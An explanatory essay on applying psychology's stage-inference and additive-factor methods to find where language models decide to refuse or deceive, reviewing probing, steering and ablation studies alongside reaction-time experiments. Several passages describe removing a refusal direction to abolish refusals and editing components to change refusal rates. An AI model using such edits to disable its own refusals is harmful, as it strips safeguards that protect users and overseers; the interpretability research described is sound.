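# Inferring where a language model decides to refuse, deceive or pursue a goal, using the logic of processing stages

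## Stages, layers and the question of where a model decides

Stage inference is a method for working out, from experiments, which separate steps lie between an input and a response. Psychologists have used it on people since the late 1960s. It is also a natural method to try on large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models without specifying the steps, and people want to know how important behaviors such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or acting on a goal come about.

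Refusal is the simplest case. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the model refuses, but if the user asks how to make soap, it explains. The two computations diverge somewhere between request and reply, and the place where the model decided could mean at least three things. It could be a depth, meaning how far the computation had gone through the model's layers. It could be a token position, meaning which word of the prompt the model was processing. Or it could be a point in the generated text, because a model writes its reply piece by piece and may decide before the first word or after a page of reasoning.

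### How a transformer writes a reply

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in a way that suits questions about where in a model something happens. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The small models that researchers often study have between a dozen and about fifty layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The attention heads copy information from earlier token positions into the current one, and they are the only route by which information moves between positions. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

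Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Both add to it, and researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream. At the top of the stack:

final vector = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the feed-forward networks added

The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, which gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each component contributes directly to each logit (leaving aside a rescaling step). Researchers can therefore calculate how much a given layer changes the difference between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure". This direct contribution is only part of a component's influence, since its output also feeds into later layers.

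Each pass through the layers produces one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs all the layers again to produce the next, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. Later passes can use vectors from earlier ones through attention. Computation therefore proceeds in order through the layers within a pass, and then from one pass to the next. For example, the first layer's work on the fiftieth generated token comes after the last layer's work on the forty-ninth.

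Researchers have four main tools for studying these vectors, which they also call activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the activations at a given layer and position. An accurate probe shows that the information is present but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses it. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average. Activation patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. In *Refusal mechanisms*, a set of experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, one run uses a harmful prompt and the other a harmless one. If inserting a piece of the harmful run into the harmless run produces a refusal, that piece contained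 something sufficient to cause refusal.

### Depth, position and moment

Probes and interventions can point to different layers. In a 28-layer model studied in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts separated clearly at every layer above the fourth, and best between layers 6 and 10. But at layer 7, where the separation was widest, no strength of intervention could both remove refusal from harmful prompts and induce it on harmless ones. At the layer the researchers finally chose, removing the direction abolished refusal, and adding it made the model refuse 94% of harmless prompts.

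A layer number also means little without a token position, because the same layer can do different things at different tokens. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) summarises a study of prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. In the early layers, the true fact is represented mainly at the token that names the subject, and the false claim at the token that states the attribute. Later layers bring the two together at the last position, where the false claim usually dominates. Strengthening attention at two or three chosen places raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%.

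The evidence conflicts on when a model decides, perhaps because the tasks differ so much. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that write out their reasoning and then choose whether to call a tool. A probe could decode that choice with high confidence before the reply began, in some cases before any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction flipped the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the flipped choice. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, found the reverse. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, its probe scored at most 0.68 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, hardly better than a classifier that saw only the text. The score rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning.

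The late jump in *Why2Speak* may not show that the second model decided late. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a probe for the final answer performed at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and reached 0.857 one token before. A probe that close to the answer may be detecting the word about to appear rather than a commitment that guides what follows. Any sudden rise just before a model writes "I can't" could have the same explanation. The problem isn't universal, since the final answer did dominate the signal in one of the paper's settings.

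A single study of refusal shows the differences among all three senses. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. They found that the model represented harm in the middle layers and produced the refusal at the end. They computed a harm direction by subtracting the average activations for benign prompts from the average for harmful ones. At layer 11, this direction was almost the same in every language they tested. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer. This change was small in the early layers and largest at layer 18.

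Kompella and Mahajan then steered the model by adding the harm direction at layer 10. When they added it during a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. When they added it again at every generated token, 65% of the harmful requests that the model had been answering turned into refusals, against 4% of benign ones. A random vector of the same size flipped about 13%. In a separate sweep across layers, the success rate was 93% at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14. They conclude that refusal takes shape over the course of generation. The comparison between single-pass and repeated steering is imperfect because the first test scored the probability of a refusal token and the second scored whole replies. The result also rests on one model, because the second model they examined does not write out its reasoning and so could not be used to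 check this part of the account.

### A stage is something done

The psychologist Saul Sternberg, who devised the best-known form of stage inference, has complained that readers confuse diagrams of processes, which happen one after another, with diagrams of processors, the parts that carry them out. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, gives the example of reading a word. A reader may first identify a letter one way and then revise that identification using the letters around it. The revision is a later stage, but it may use the same letter-perceiving machinery as the first identification.

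A stage, in the sense used here, is a process, while a transformer's layers are the processors that carry it out, so a stage need not occupy a block of adjacent layers. During generation, every layer runs again for every token, so the same layer can take part in different stages. Looped models also send each token through the same block of layers several times, so a layer number doesn't identify a single moment even in the processing of one token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the block performs a similar sequence of operations on every cycle, and that this sequence often resembles the one an ordinary model spreads over its full depth.

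Some researchers tie stages to depth. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several families of models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and most of the damage came from changing the first and last layers. From this and other evidence, they proposed four stages in which the model joins word pieces into whole entities, builds features of their meaning, converts those features into candidate next tokens, and finally suppresses the poor candidates. They add that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may host several stages at once, and that individual tokens may take different paths. If deleting a middle layer barely changes the model's output, it is hard to argue that any process depends on that layer alone.

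The same distinction applies to deception. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, the algorithm it follows and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. Questions about the algorithm include how a model combines its inputs to arrive at a lie or a true answer, while questions about the parts include whether its representations of the truth and of an intention to deceive sit in particular layers or spread across the network. They observe that most interpretability research has studied the parts. Stage inference is aimed at the algorithm, and answering one kind of question doesn't answer the other.

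### Why the location matters

A developer who wants a probe to warn them before a model does something harmful has to choose which layer to read and when. On the tool-calling tasks that Esakkiraja and colleagues used, the probe could often work before the reasoning began, but on the task in *Why2Speak*, a probe used halfway through the reasoning would have been close to useless.

The components that produce a behaviour may be poor targets for changing it. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found that feed-forward components in the last layers write refusals, while attention in layer 18 pushes against them. They measured the damage from each edit by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Halving the opposing attention turned 54% of the wrongly answered requests into refusals and raised perplexity by 9%. Tripling one of the components that wrote refusals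 produced no more refusals, multiplied perplexity by about 24 and reduced the output to repetition. Editing only the individual attention heads that their analysis had identified changed almost nothing. They caution that the ranking is rough because the success rates come from different sets of prompts, but the gap between 9% and a factor of 24 is large enough that it should hold anyway.

Locating the decision to refuse can also help explain why a model recognises harm but doesn't act on it. Sarvam-30B represents harm similarly in all six languages, but its refusals are less reliable outside English. The second model in the study, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. If the fault lies after recognition, more training in spotting harm may not fix it. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) similarly reports that, without the attention heads that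 encode refusal, even very large increases in harm recognition produce no refusals.

### The psychologists' idea, and who has tried it

Psychologists faced a version of this problem without access to the parts, so they timed people. In one experiment that Sternberg discusses, people named the colour in which a word was printed. They were slower when the colour was pale, and slower when the word spelled the name of a different colour. The two delays roughly added up, since paleness added about the same delay whether or not the word conflicted with the colour. We would expect this if paleness slows one process, telling colours apart, and conflict slows a later one, retrieving the colour's name. If the delays had depended on each other, it would have been more natural to guess that both factors influence some process. This reasoning is called the additive-factor method, and Sternberg cautions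 that additive effects support the two-stage account without proving it. For a language model, one could vary the harmfulness of a request and the language it is written in, in every combination, and test whether their effects on some measure of refusal add.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that applies the additive-factor method by name to refusal or deception. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend techniques from cognitive psychology for studying language models, including similarity judgements, word associations and tests for parallel processing, but the additive-factor method is not among them.

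Parts of this approach already exist in separate papers. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a design that crosses three features of a prompt (format, persona and urgency) in 27 combinations and calculates how far their joint effect departs from the sum of their separate effects. It uses this departure to flag prompts that fail badly, but draws no inference about stages. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies a two-by-two design to the model's internals, crossing whether an answer is correct with whether the model judges it correct. Its contrasts are built to cancel out the interaction, which is the quantity Sternberg's method would examine.

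*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests whether Gemma-2-9B-IT has two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. Layer-by-layer ablations favoured separate circuits. The argument relies on damaging one kind of refusal while sparing the other, an approach related to the additive-factor method but based on different assumptions.

A failed search is weak evidence that nobody has done the work. Researchers could have crossed two factors and tested their interaction on refusal without mentioning Sternberg or stages, and the companies that train the largest models don't publish everything they try.

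## Inferring stages from factors that affect different processes

### Donders' subtraction

In 1868 the Dutch scientist Franciscus Donders tried to time the steps of thought by subtraction. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, describes his three tasks. In the simple task, a person presses a button as soon as a light comes on. In the go/no-go task, the person presses for a green light but not for a red one. In the choice task, the person presses one button for green and another for red. Donders thought that the steps built up like this:

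simple time = perceive the signal + move

go/no-go time = perceive the signal + tell the lights apart + move

choice time = perceive the signal + tell the lights apart + choose a response + move

Subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time should therefore leave the time needed to choose a response. Subtracting the simple time from the go/no-go time should leave the time needed to tell the lights apart.

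This works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion, which may well be false. Someone who expects to choose between two buttons might look at the light for longer, or have a finger less ready to press. Some later studies found that people were faster on the choice task than on the go/no-go task, which is impossible if the choice task contains all of the go/no-go task and more. The chapter attributes this to practice. People get faster at any task they repeat, so times from two tasks are comparable only if people are equally practised at both.

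The method also requires an experimenter to know what the steps in a task are before timing any of them. This is because, according to Pachella (1973) in *The Interpretation of Reaction Time in Information Processing Research*, the comparison task must contain every process in the main task except the one of interest.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes a way to test for pure insertion. It takes four tasks: a basic one, one that adds step B, one that adds step C, and one that adds both. If insertion is pure, B takes the same time with or without C:

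time with B and C − time with C = time with B − basic time

He adds that brain-imaging researchers also subtract one task from another, usually without testing the assumption. Researchers who study language models use subtraction in a similar way. For example, Kompella and Mahajan's harm direction comes from a subtraction, and it isolates harm only if the harmful and benign prompts don't differ in other ways that affect the activations.

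### Changing a stage instead of adding one

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method, which keeps the task the same and changes how long its stages take, so it does not have to assume pure insertion.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) had eight students memorise a list of one to six digits, then showed them a digit and asked whether it was on the list. Their average response time rose by about 38 ms for each digit on the list, following a nearly straight line with an intercept of 397 ms. He took the 38 ms to be the time for one comparison in memory, and the 397 ms to cover everything else, such as seeing the digit and pulling a lever. A longer list makes the search stage longer but presumably adds no new stage.

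That estimate still assumes that the length of the list affects only the search. We can test such assumptions by varying a second factor. *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* reports that the length of the list and whether it was already active in memory had additive effects on reaction time, as we would expect if people first activate the list and then search it.

The general argument is short. Suppose that a response requires process A and then process B, that factor F changes only how long A takes, and that factor G changes only how long B takes. This is selective influence. If u(F) is the average duration of A and v(G) the average duration of B, then:

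average reaction time = u(F) + v(G)

With two levels of each factor there are four averages. Write M21 for the average when F is at level 2 and G is at level 1, and so on. The interaction contrast is then:

M22 − M21 − M12 + M11

= [u(2) + v(2)] − [u(2) + v(1)] − [u(1) + v(2)] + [u(1) + v(1)]

= 0

This result holds even if the two durations are correlated across trials, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means.

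Now suppose that both factors act on A. A's duration is then u(F, G) and B's is the same in every condition, so the contrast is u(2,2) − u(2,1) − u(1,2) + u(1,1), which need not be zero.

Here is an invented example. People see a digit, which is either clean or smudged, and either name it or say the next number. Their average times in milliseconds are:

| | Name the digit | Say the next number |
|---|---|---|
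| Clean | 400 | 500 |
| Smudged | 450 | 550 |

The contrast is 550 − 450 − 500 + 400 = 0. Smudging adds 50 ms under either instruction, so it probably slows a process that the instruction doesn't affect, such as identifying the digit. If the bottom-right time were 630 ms instead, the contrast would be 80 ms. Smudging would add 50 ms when people named the digit and 130 ms when they said the next number, and we would suspect that the two factors affect some process in common.

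In a stage model, factors that share no stage must have additive effects, so if two factors interact, they must affect at least one stage in common. Inferring separate stages from additive effects is less certain, because some models without stages also produce additive effects. Neither pattern shows which process comes first, because u + v is the same in either order.

### What a lost night's sleep slows down

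A real experiment by Andries Sanders and colleagues, which Sternberg reanalyses, had almost the same design. Sixteen people saw the digits 2 to 5 as patterns of dots, either intact or degraded by extra dots. They said aloud either the digit's own name or, in an unfamiliar pairing, another digit's name ("three" for 2, "four" for 3, "five" for 4 and "two" for 5). They did the task after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory, in both the morning and the afternoon.

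Losing a night's sleep slowed responses by 17 ms when the digits were intact and by 98 ms when they were degraded, an interaction contrast of 81 ms. The third factor, whether the response rule was familiar, looked additive with each of the other two. An additive model missed the observed means by an average of 3.3 ms for degradation and response rule, and 1.0 ms for sleep and response rule. On the stage account, degradation slows the identification of the digit and an unfamiliar rule slows the selection of a response. Sleep loss would then slow identification but not selection.

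The time of day supports this division. It interacted with both sleep and degradation but not with the response rule, so it too seems to affect identification. (Sternberg's text names response selection here, apparently by a slip.)

There are some reasons for caution. The original data no longer exist, so Sternberg had to read the averages off a published graph and estimate their precision indirectly. The effect of degradation was slightly smaller under the unfamiliar rule, and with only two levels of each factor, it is unclear whether that was a trend or noise. People also failed to respond on about 11% of trials. When Sternberg analysed how often they responded, he found mostly the same pattern, except that degradation and the response rule seemed to interact slightly.

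### Dividing one task or comparing several

Other researchers have concluded that sleep loss affects all thinking, because it impairs performance on so many different tasks. Sternberg suggests that the disagreement comes from the method, since every task with measurable performance may involve some perception. If so, a purely perceptual impairment would affect all of them, and comparing tasks would never reveal that the rest of the process was intact.

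He calls the two approaches process decomposition and task comparison. Process decomposition divides the process that carries out a single task into parts. Task comparison looks for factors that affect some tasks and not others. Its most valued result is a double dissociation, in which one factor impairs the first task but not the second and another factor does the reverse, as when two brain injuries each impair a different task. A double dissociation is good evidence that the tasks depend on different things, but it doesn't show how either task divides into steps. Each task might consist of several processes, or of a single process that uses a different brain region from the other task.

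Comparing how a model refuses with how it summarises a document would be task comparison. Varying the harmfulness of requests that the model must either answer or refuse is closer to process decomposition, but keeping the instructions the same doesn't guarantee that the process stays the same. Sternberg requires that a factor change how the existing operations run without adding, deleting or replacing any. Writing a request in Hindi instead of English might break this rule if the model adds something like a translation step, and an experimenter who overlooked that step would have the same problem as Donders.

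### Pure and composite measures

Sternberg's 2001 paper extends the reasoning beyond reaction time. In it, he counts two parts of a process, A and B, as modules if each can be changed without changing the other, a property he calls separate modifiability. The evidence for this property is selective influence, in which a factor F changes A but not B, and a factor G changes B but not A.

Mental processes can't be observed directly, so they have to be inferred from measurements. A pure measure reflects only one of the processes. It is a direct pure measure if each process has its own data, and a derived pure measure if different calculations on the same data yield a measure for each process. A composite measure, such as reaction time, reflects several processes, so using it also requires an assumption about how their contributions combine, called a combination rule.

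An experiment with rats by the psychologist Seth Roberts provides a clear example of derived pure measures. A light or sound came on, and on some trials pressing a lever after a fixed delay produced food. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the time when food would normally have come, then slowed down. Roberts calculated the time of this peak and the rate of pressing at the peak. Increasing the delay from 20 to 40 seconds moved the peak by 20 seconds and left the peak rate almost unchanged. Raising the share of trials with food from 20% to 80% increased the peak rate by 42 presses a minute and moved the peak by only about one second. This suggests that the rat has a clock separate from whatever controls how fast it presses.

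All four results matter. If we knew only that the delay moved the peak without changing the rate, we couldn't rule out that nothing affects the rate. The effect of food on the rate rules that out. Without the fourth result, that food barely moved the peak, we would have no evidence that the control of pressing can change while the clock stays the same.

Any such experiment tests several hypotheses together:

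| Measure | Hypotheses tested together | Result that supports them |
|---|---|---|
| A pure measure of each process | A and B are separately modifiable, and each measure reflects only one of them | F changes A's measure but not B's, and G changes B's but not A's |
| A composite measure with summation | A and B are separately modifiable, and their contributions add | F adds the same amount at every level of G |
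| A composite measure with multiplication | A and B are separately modifiable, and their contributions multiply and are uncorrelated | F multiplies the measure by the same ratio at every level of G |

A positive result supports all the hypotheses in its row, but a negative result doesn't show which of them is wrong. The processes may be inseparable, the measure may be impure, the combination rule may be mistaken, or the experimenter may have chosen factors that affect both processes. Sternberg concludes that experiments can demonstrate modularity but not its absence, although repeated failures should make us doubt the proposed division. Researchers can learn more from a failure if they name the factors in advance. If the hypothesis is that harmfulness affects only recognition and that a system prompt affects only the decision to refuse, an interaction counts against that hypothesis, but another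 pair of factors might still separate the two processes.

The combination rule matters because, as Pachella notes, stretching or compressing a measurement scale can create or remove many interactions. He regards reaction time as fairly safe from this problem because time is itself the quantity of interest, so there is no good reason to take, say, its square root. Other measures are less safe. Sternberg reanalyses an experiment in which hunger and the frequency of reward had multiplicative effects on the rate at which rats pressed a lever. After he took logarithms, an additive model explained 99.89% of the variance in the average rates. He accepts this as evidence for two modules only because there is a plausible mechanism by which the effects of two processes would multiply, and finding a transformation that removes the interaction wouldn't be enough on its own.

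Both kinds of measure also require evidence that something does not change, and noisy data can hide a change. Sternberg therefore wants researchers to report how large an effect they could have missed. One option is the type of test that regulators use to decide whether two drugs are equivalent, which assumes a difference unless the data show that it is negligible.

### Sensitivity and criterion

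The best-known derived pure measures come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can detect something from how willing they are to report it. Suppose a person sees a bright light on half the trials and a slightly dimmer one on the rest, and has to say which one appeared. According to the theory, each light produces internal evidence that varies in amount from trial to trial, and the person says "bright" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

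The usual formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for each light, and that both curves have the same spread. Measure evidence in units of that spread, counting from the midpoint between the two curves. The bright curve then has its centre at d′/2 and the dim curve at −d′/2, where d′ is the distance between them. Let c be the position of the criterion, H the share of bright trials on which the person says "bright" (hits), and FA the share of dim trials on which they say it (false alarms). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

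z(H) = d′/2 − c

z(FA) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second line from the first gives one measure, and adding them gives the other:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The same calculation would work for refusals. If a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, d′ is about 2 and c is 0. If a new system prompt lowers those rates to 69% and 7%, d′ is still about 2 but c rises to 0.5. The model tells the two kinds of request apart as well as before, but it needs more evidence of harm before it refuses. Someone who looked only at harmful requests would see refusals fall by 15 percentage points and might conclude that the model had become worse at recognising harm.

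This reasoning assumes that the bell curves have equal spread, which Sternberg warns is often false. If their spreads differ, a shift in the criterion alone can change the calculated d′. One can check the assumption by plotting z(H) against z(FA) as the criterion moves. If the assumption holds, the points should form a straight line with a slope of 1.

It is also an open question whether sensitivity and criterion are separately modifiable. There is good evidence that d′, the measure of sensitivity, changes with the stimulus and stays constant when experimenters change the rewards for each kind of answer. But up to 2001, experiments that set these rewards had found no measure of the criterion, in humans or animals, that stayed constant when the stimulus changed.

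Sternberg thinks that these experiments may have manipulated the wrong factor. The experimenters set the reward for each kind of correct answer, but some animal studies suggest that the criterion depends on how the rewards received are divided between the two responses. That division also depends on how often the animal is right, and therefore on the stimulus. In an experiment by McCarthy and Davison, six pigeons pecked one key for a bright light and another for a dim one, and the experimenters controlled the division of rewards directly. They crossed three divisions with five differences in brightness and ran about 1,060 trials per bird in each of the 15 conditions. The slope of the plot averaged 0.99, which supports the assumption of equal spread. The difference in brightness moved d′ from 0 to 3.6 but barely affected c, while the division of rewards changed c but not d′.

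The separation wasn't perfect, since the criteria drew slightly closer together as the lights became easier to tell apart. One statistical test detected this trend and a more focused one didn't, but in a similar experiment with more extreme rewards the trend was larger and highly significant. The result also depended on the measure used. The likelihood ratio, another common measure of the criterion, rose from about 1 to nearly 13 as brightness changed under one division of rewards. On balance, the pigeon data suggest that the two processes are approximately separate, but only with the right factor and the right measure. A study of humans that controlled rewards in the same way found a similar result.

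Two processes are also harder to separate when one uses the other's output. A decision, for example, has to depend in some sense on the evidence it uses. Sternberg therefore looks for a measure of how the later process operates rather than of what it receives. For refusal, that would mean measuring how much registered harm it takes to make a model refuse. The number of refusals wouldn't work, because a change in either process can raise it.

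### Timing stages inside the brain

The closest precedent Sternberg gives for reading a model's activations is Mouret and Hasbroucq's study of a single monkey. The monkey rested its thumb on one surface and its fingers on another, and one of the surfaces vibrated. In the easy condition the monkey had to press with the thumb or fingers that felt the vibration, and in the hard condition with the other. Meanwhile, an electrode recorded a neuron in the touch or movement area of the cortex, and the researchers noted when the neuron began a burst of firing.

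They sorted the bursts by behaviour. Sensory bursts followed the vibration closely in time, and motor bursts were closely tied to the press. To count at all, a burst had to occur between vibration and press on every correct trial of the relevant kind, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the task depended on it. These two events cut the reaction time into three intervals:

| Interval | Average duration |
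|---|---|
| Vibration to sensory burst | 39 ms |
| Sensory burst to motor burst | 142 ms |
| Motor burst to press | 63 ms |

The hard condition slowed the press by about 33 ms. The timing of the sensory bursts changed by no more than about a millisecond, but the motor bursts came 27 to 31 ms later, which is nearly the whole delay. The extra time therefore seems to fall in the middle interval, where the monkey presumably selects its response.

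This experiment only partly demonstrates that the three processes are separately modifiable. A full demonstration needs three factors and nine results, and Sternberg counts three of the nine here. No factor clearly changed the first or last interval, so the measures of those intervals may be insensitive. The electrode recorded only one neuron at a time, so the experimenters had to estimate the middle interval by combining different sets of trials. Language model researchers have an advantage because they can record every activation on the same input, but layer numbers don't measure time in milliseconds.

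More than half of the sensory bursts came from the movement area, and about a third of the motor bursts came from the touch area. Defining the stages by region would therefore have mixed sensory and motor bursts together. Someone who assigns recognition to a model's middle layers and refusal to its late ones could mix those two stages in the same way.

Smulders and colleagues obtained a more complete result in a study of 14 people. They recorded a scalp signal that appears when the brain starts to prepare one hand rather than the other. People saw a digit, intact or degraded, and responded with one keystroke or three. Degrading the digit lengthened the interval before the signal by 34 ms and the interval after it by 1 ms. Requiring three keystrokes lengthened the first interval by 4 ms, which was within the margin of error, and the second by 21 ms. In an analysis of the reaction times alone,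 the two factors added 35 and 25 ms, with an interaction of 2 ms, give or take 5. The analyses with and without the scalp signal thus divided the process in the same way and gave fairly similar sizes for each effect.

But separately modifiable processes need not run one after the other. Osman and colleagues used the same scalp signal in a task where people used a character's position to choose which hand to respond with, and its identity as a letter or a digit to decide whether to respond. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision whether to respond by 43 ms and had no reliable effect on the choice of hand. Making the rule for choosing a hand harder delayed that choice by 121 ms and had no reliable effect on the decision whether to respond. If the processes had run in sequence, delaying the first would have delayed the second, so Sternberg concludes that they ran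 in parallel. This would also explain why the harder rule for choosing a hand added only 16 ms to the reaction time, since people could not respond until both processes had finished.

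## Why additive effects may not reveal separate stages

Additive effects may not come from separate stages, because other arrangements can produce the same pattern. The processes may overlap in time, only one of them may run on each trial, or a single process may perform both functions. Inferring a shared stage from an interaction can also be wrong, because separate processes that run side by side can produce an interaction.

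How much this matters depends on how often the alternatives produce additive effects. If, for example, separate stages always produced them and the alternatives did so one time in five, additive data would multiply the odds in favour of separate stages by five. If the alternatives nearly always produced them too, the data would barely change the odds.

### Processes that overlap

In a stage model, each process finishes before the next one starts. In 1979 the psychologist James McClelland proposed a cascade model, in which each process passes on its results as they develop. *Reading Aloud* compares this to water running down a flight of stairs. The later process starts almost at once, using poor information that keeps improving.

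A simple cascade has two processes. The output of process 1, x₁, climbs towards a final level of 1, and the output of process 2, x₂, chases x₁:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁)/τ₁

dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂)/τ₂

The time constants τ₁ and τ₂ are larger for slower processes. If they differ, then:

x₂(t) = 1 − [τ₁e^(−t/τ₁) − τ₂e^(−t/τ₂)] / (τ₁ − τ₂)

Suppose that a person responds when x₂ reaches 0.7, that factor F raises τ₁ from 100 to 150 ms, and that factor G does the same to τ₂. The response times in milliseconds are:

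| | Process 2 fast | Process 2 slow |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 fast | 244 | 304 |
| Process 1 slow | 304 | 366 |

Each factor adds about 60 ms, and the interaction contrast is only 2 ms, too small for most experiments to detect. The effects are nearly additive because the average delay of the rising curve is exactly τ₁ + τ₂, and the time at which the curve crosses a moderate threshold depends mostly on that sum. The approximation gets worse at extreme thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, the contrast is nearly a fifth of either effect.

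If both factors act on process 1 instead, each multiplying τ₁ by 1.5, the contrast at the original threshold rises to about 28 ms. McClelland found the same pattern, in which factors that change the speeds of different processes have nearly additive effects and factors that change the speed of the same process tend to interact. The cascade therefore imitates the stage model in both respects. (McClelland also considered factors that change the final level of a process's output rather than its speed, to which this result doesn't apply.)

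Gregory Ashby worked out the model's exact predictions in 1982, and the resulting model can produce nearly additive effects on both the mean and the variance of reaction times. *Overlapping stage models and reaction time additivity* (Miller, van der Ham and Sanders, 1995) considered a wider range of models with overlapping processes. According to Sternberg, many of these models produced nearly additive effects on means, but only a few did so on variances. But in another family of overlapping models, which Miller explored in 1993, the effects were generally not additive.

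A transformer could contain a cascade of this kind across its layers, because each layer reads whatever is in the residual stream at that point. A process that prepares a refusal could therefore start from an incomplete representation of harm that later layers continue to refine.

### Only one process on each trial

Mean response times can also be additive when two processes never run on the same trial. In the alternate-pathways model that Roberts and Sternberg described in 1993, the person takes one of two routes to the response on each trial. Factor F affects only the time on route A, and factor G affects only the time on route B.

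Suppose people take each route half the time, and each route takes 300 ms normally and 400 ms when its factor slows it. The average is 300 ms with neither factor, 350 ms with one, and 400 ms with both. These effects add exactly, although there is no sequence of stages.

The variances distinguish this model from a stage model. Every response takes 300 ms when neither factor is present and 400 ms when both are, so the variance is zero in both conditions. With only one factor, half the responses take 300 ms and half take 400 ms, so the variance is 2,500. The interaction contrast for variance is therefore 0 − 2,500 − 2,500 + 0 = −5,000. In a stage model, it would be zero if the stage durations were independent.

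Roberts and Sternberg also compared whole distributions. T12 is a reaction time with F at level 1 and G at level 2. In the summation test, if there are two stages with independent durations, adding a random T11 to a random T22 should give the same distribution as adding a random T12 to a random T21, because both totals contain one duration from each stage at each level. In the mixture test, if the alternate-pathways model is right, pooling the T11 and T22 trials should give the same distribution as pooling the T12 and T21 trials.

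They applied these ideas to experiments on detection, identification, classification and overlapping tasks. The stage model passed the summation test remarkably well, and the alternate-pathways model failed on both the variances and the mixture test. A cascade model can produce nearly additive variances, so they tested it by working out which combinations of statistics it allows. The data contradicted the cascade model, and even its best-fitting version predicted too much variance.

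This is good evidence for stages in those experiments, but it doesn't validate every other inference from additive means, because a different task might involve a cascade. The summation test and the prediction about variances also assume that stage durations are independent, so they test a stronger stage model than the additive-factor method needs. Sternberg acknowledges that without some such assumption, there are few ways to tell stage models from some of their rivals.

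### One process that mimics two

Cascades and alternate pathways still contain two processes. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, argues that additive effects don't even require that. Suppose a task has one module, and both factors feed into the single quantity on which it works:

E = uF + vG

The constants u and v set how much each factor contributes. If reaction time rises linearly with E, the effects of F and G must be additive.

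This account also fits the earlier example of the smudged digits. If smudging adds 50 units of difficulty and the instruction to say the next number adds 100, a single process that takes 400 ms plus 1 ms per unit would take 400, 450, 500 and 550 ms in the four conditions. These are the same times that suggested two stages.

An interaction doesn't show how many modules there are either. If the measure rises with E along an S-shaped curve, a factor will have a larger effect on the steep part than on the flat parts. Even a crossover interaction, in which a factor's effect reverses direction, can come from one module. Suppose the module's output rises from 10 at E = 1 to 30 at E = 3, then falls back to 10 at E = 5. If E starts at 1 and F and G each add 2 to it, F raises the output by 20 when G is absent and lowers it by 20 when G is present.

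Henson expects real modules to be nonlinear, since a chain of linear modules could do nothing that one linear module couldn't. Neural networks use nonlinear functions between their layers for the same reason. Nonlinearity somewhat weakens his example of additivity, because a curved response to E will usually produce an interaction. But almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Additive effects are therefore stronger evidence of separate stages when they are large and each factor has several levels, because a single curved process is then less likely to look straight.

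### The reversed association

Henson's solution is to take two measures instead of one. He looks for a pattern called a reversed association, which John Dunn and Kim Kirsner described in 1988. It needs only one factor, with three levels. Here is an invented example:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Measure B | 5 | 15 | 8 |

Both measures rise from level 1 to level 2, but A rises and B falls from level 2 to level 3. Suppose both reflect the output of a single module, and each is monotonic, meaning it always rises or always falls as the output increases. Because A and B moved together from level 1 to level 2, they must respond to the output in the same direction. They should then also have moved together from level 2 to level 3, but they didn't, so a single module can't explain both, however nonlinear it is.

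A single module could make A rise at every step while B falls at every step, because B might decrease as the module's output increases. Plotting A against B gives a more general check. If all the points lie on a curve that only rises or only falls, a single module could have produced them.

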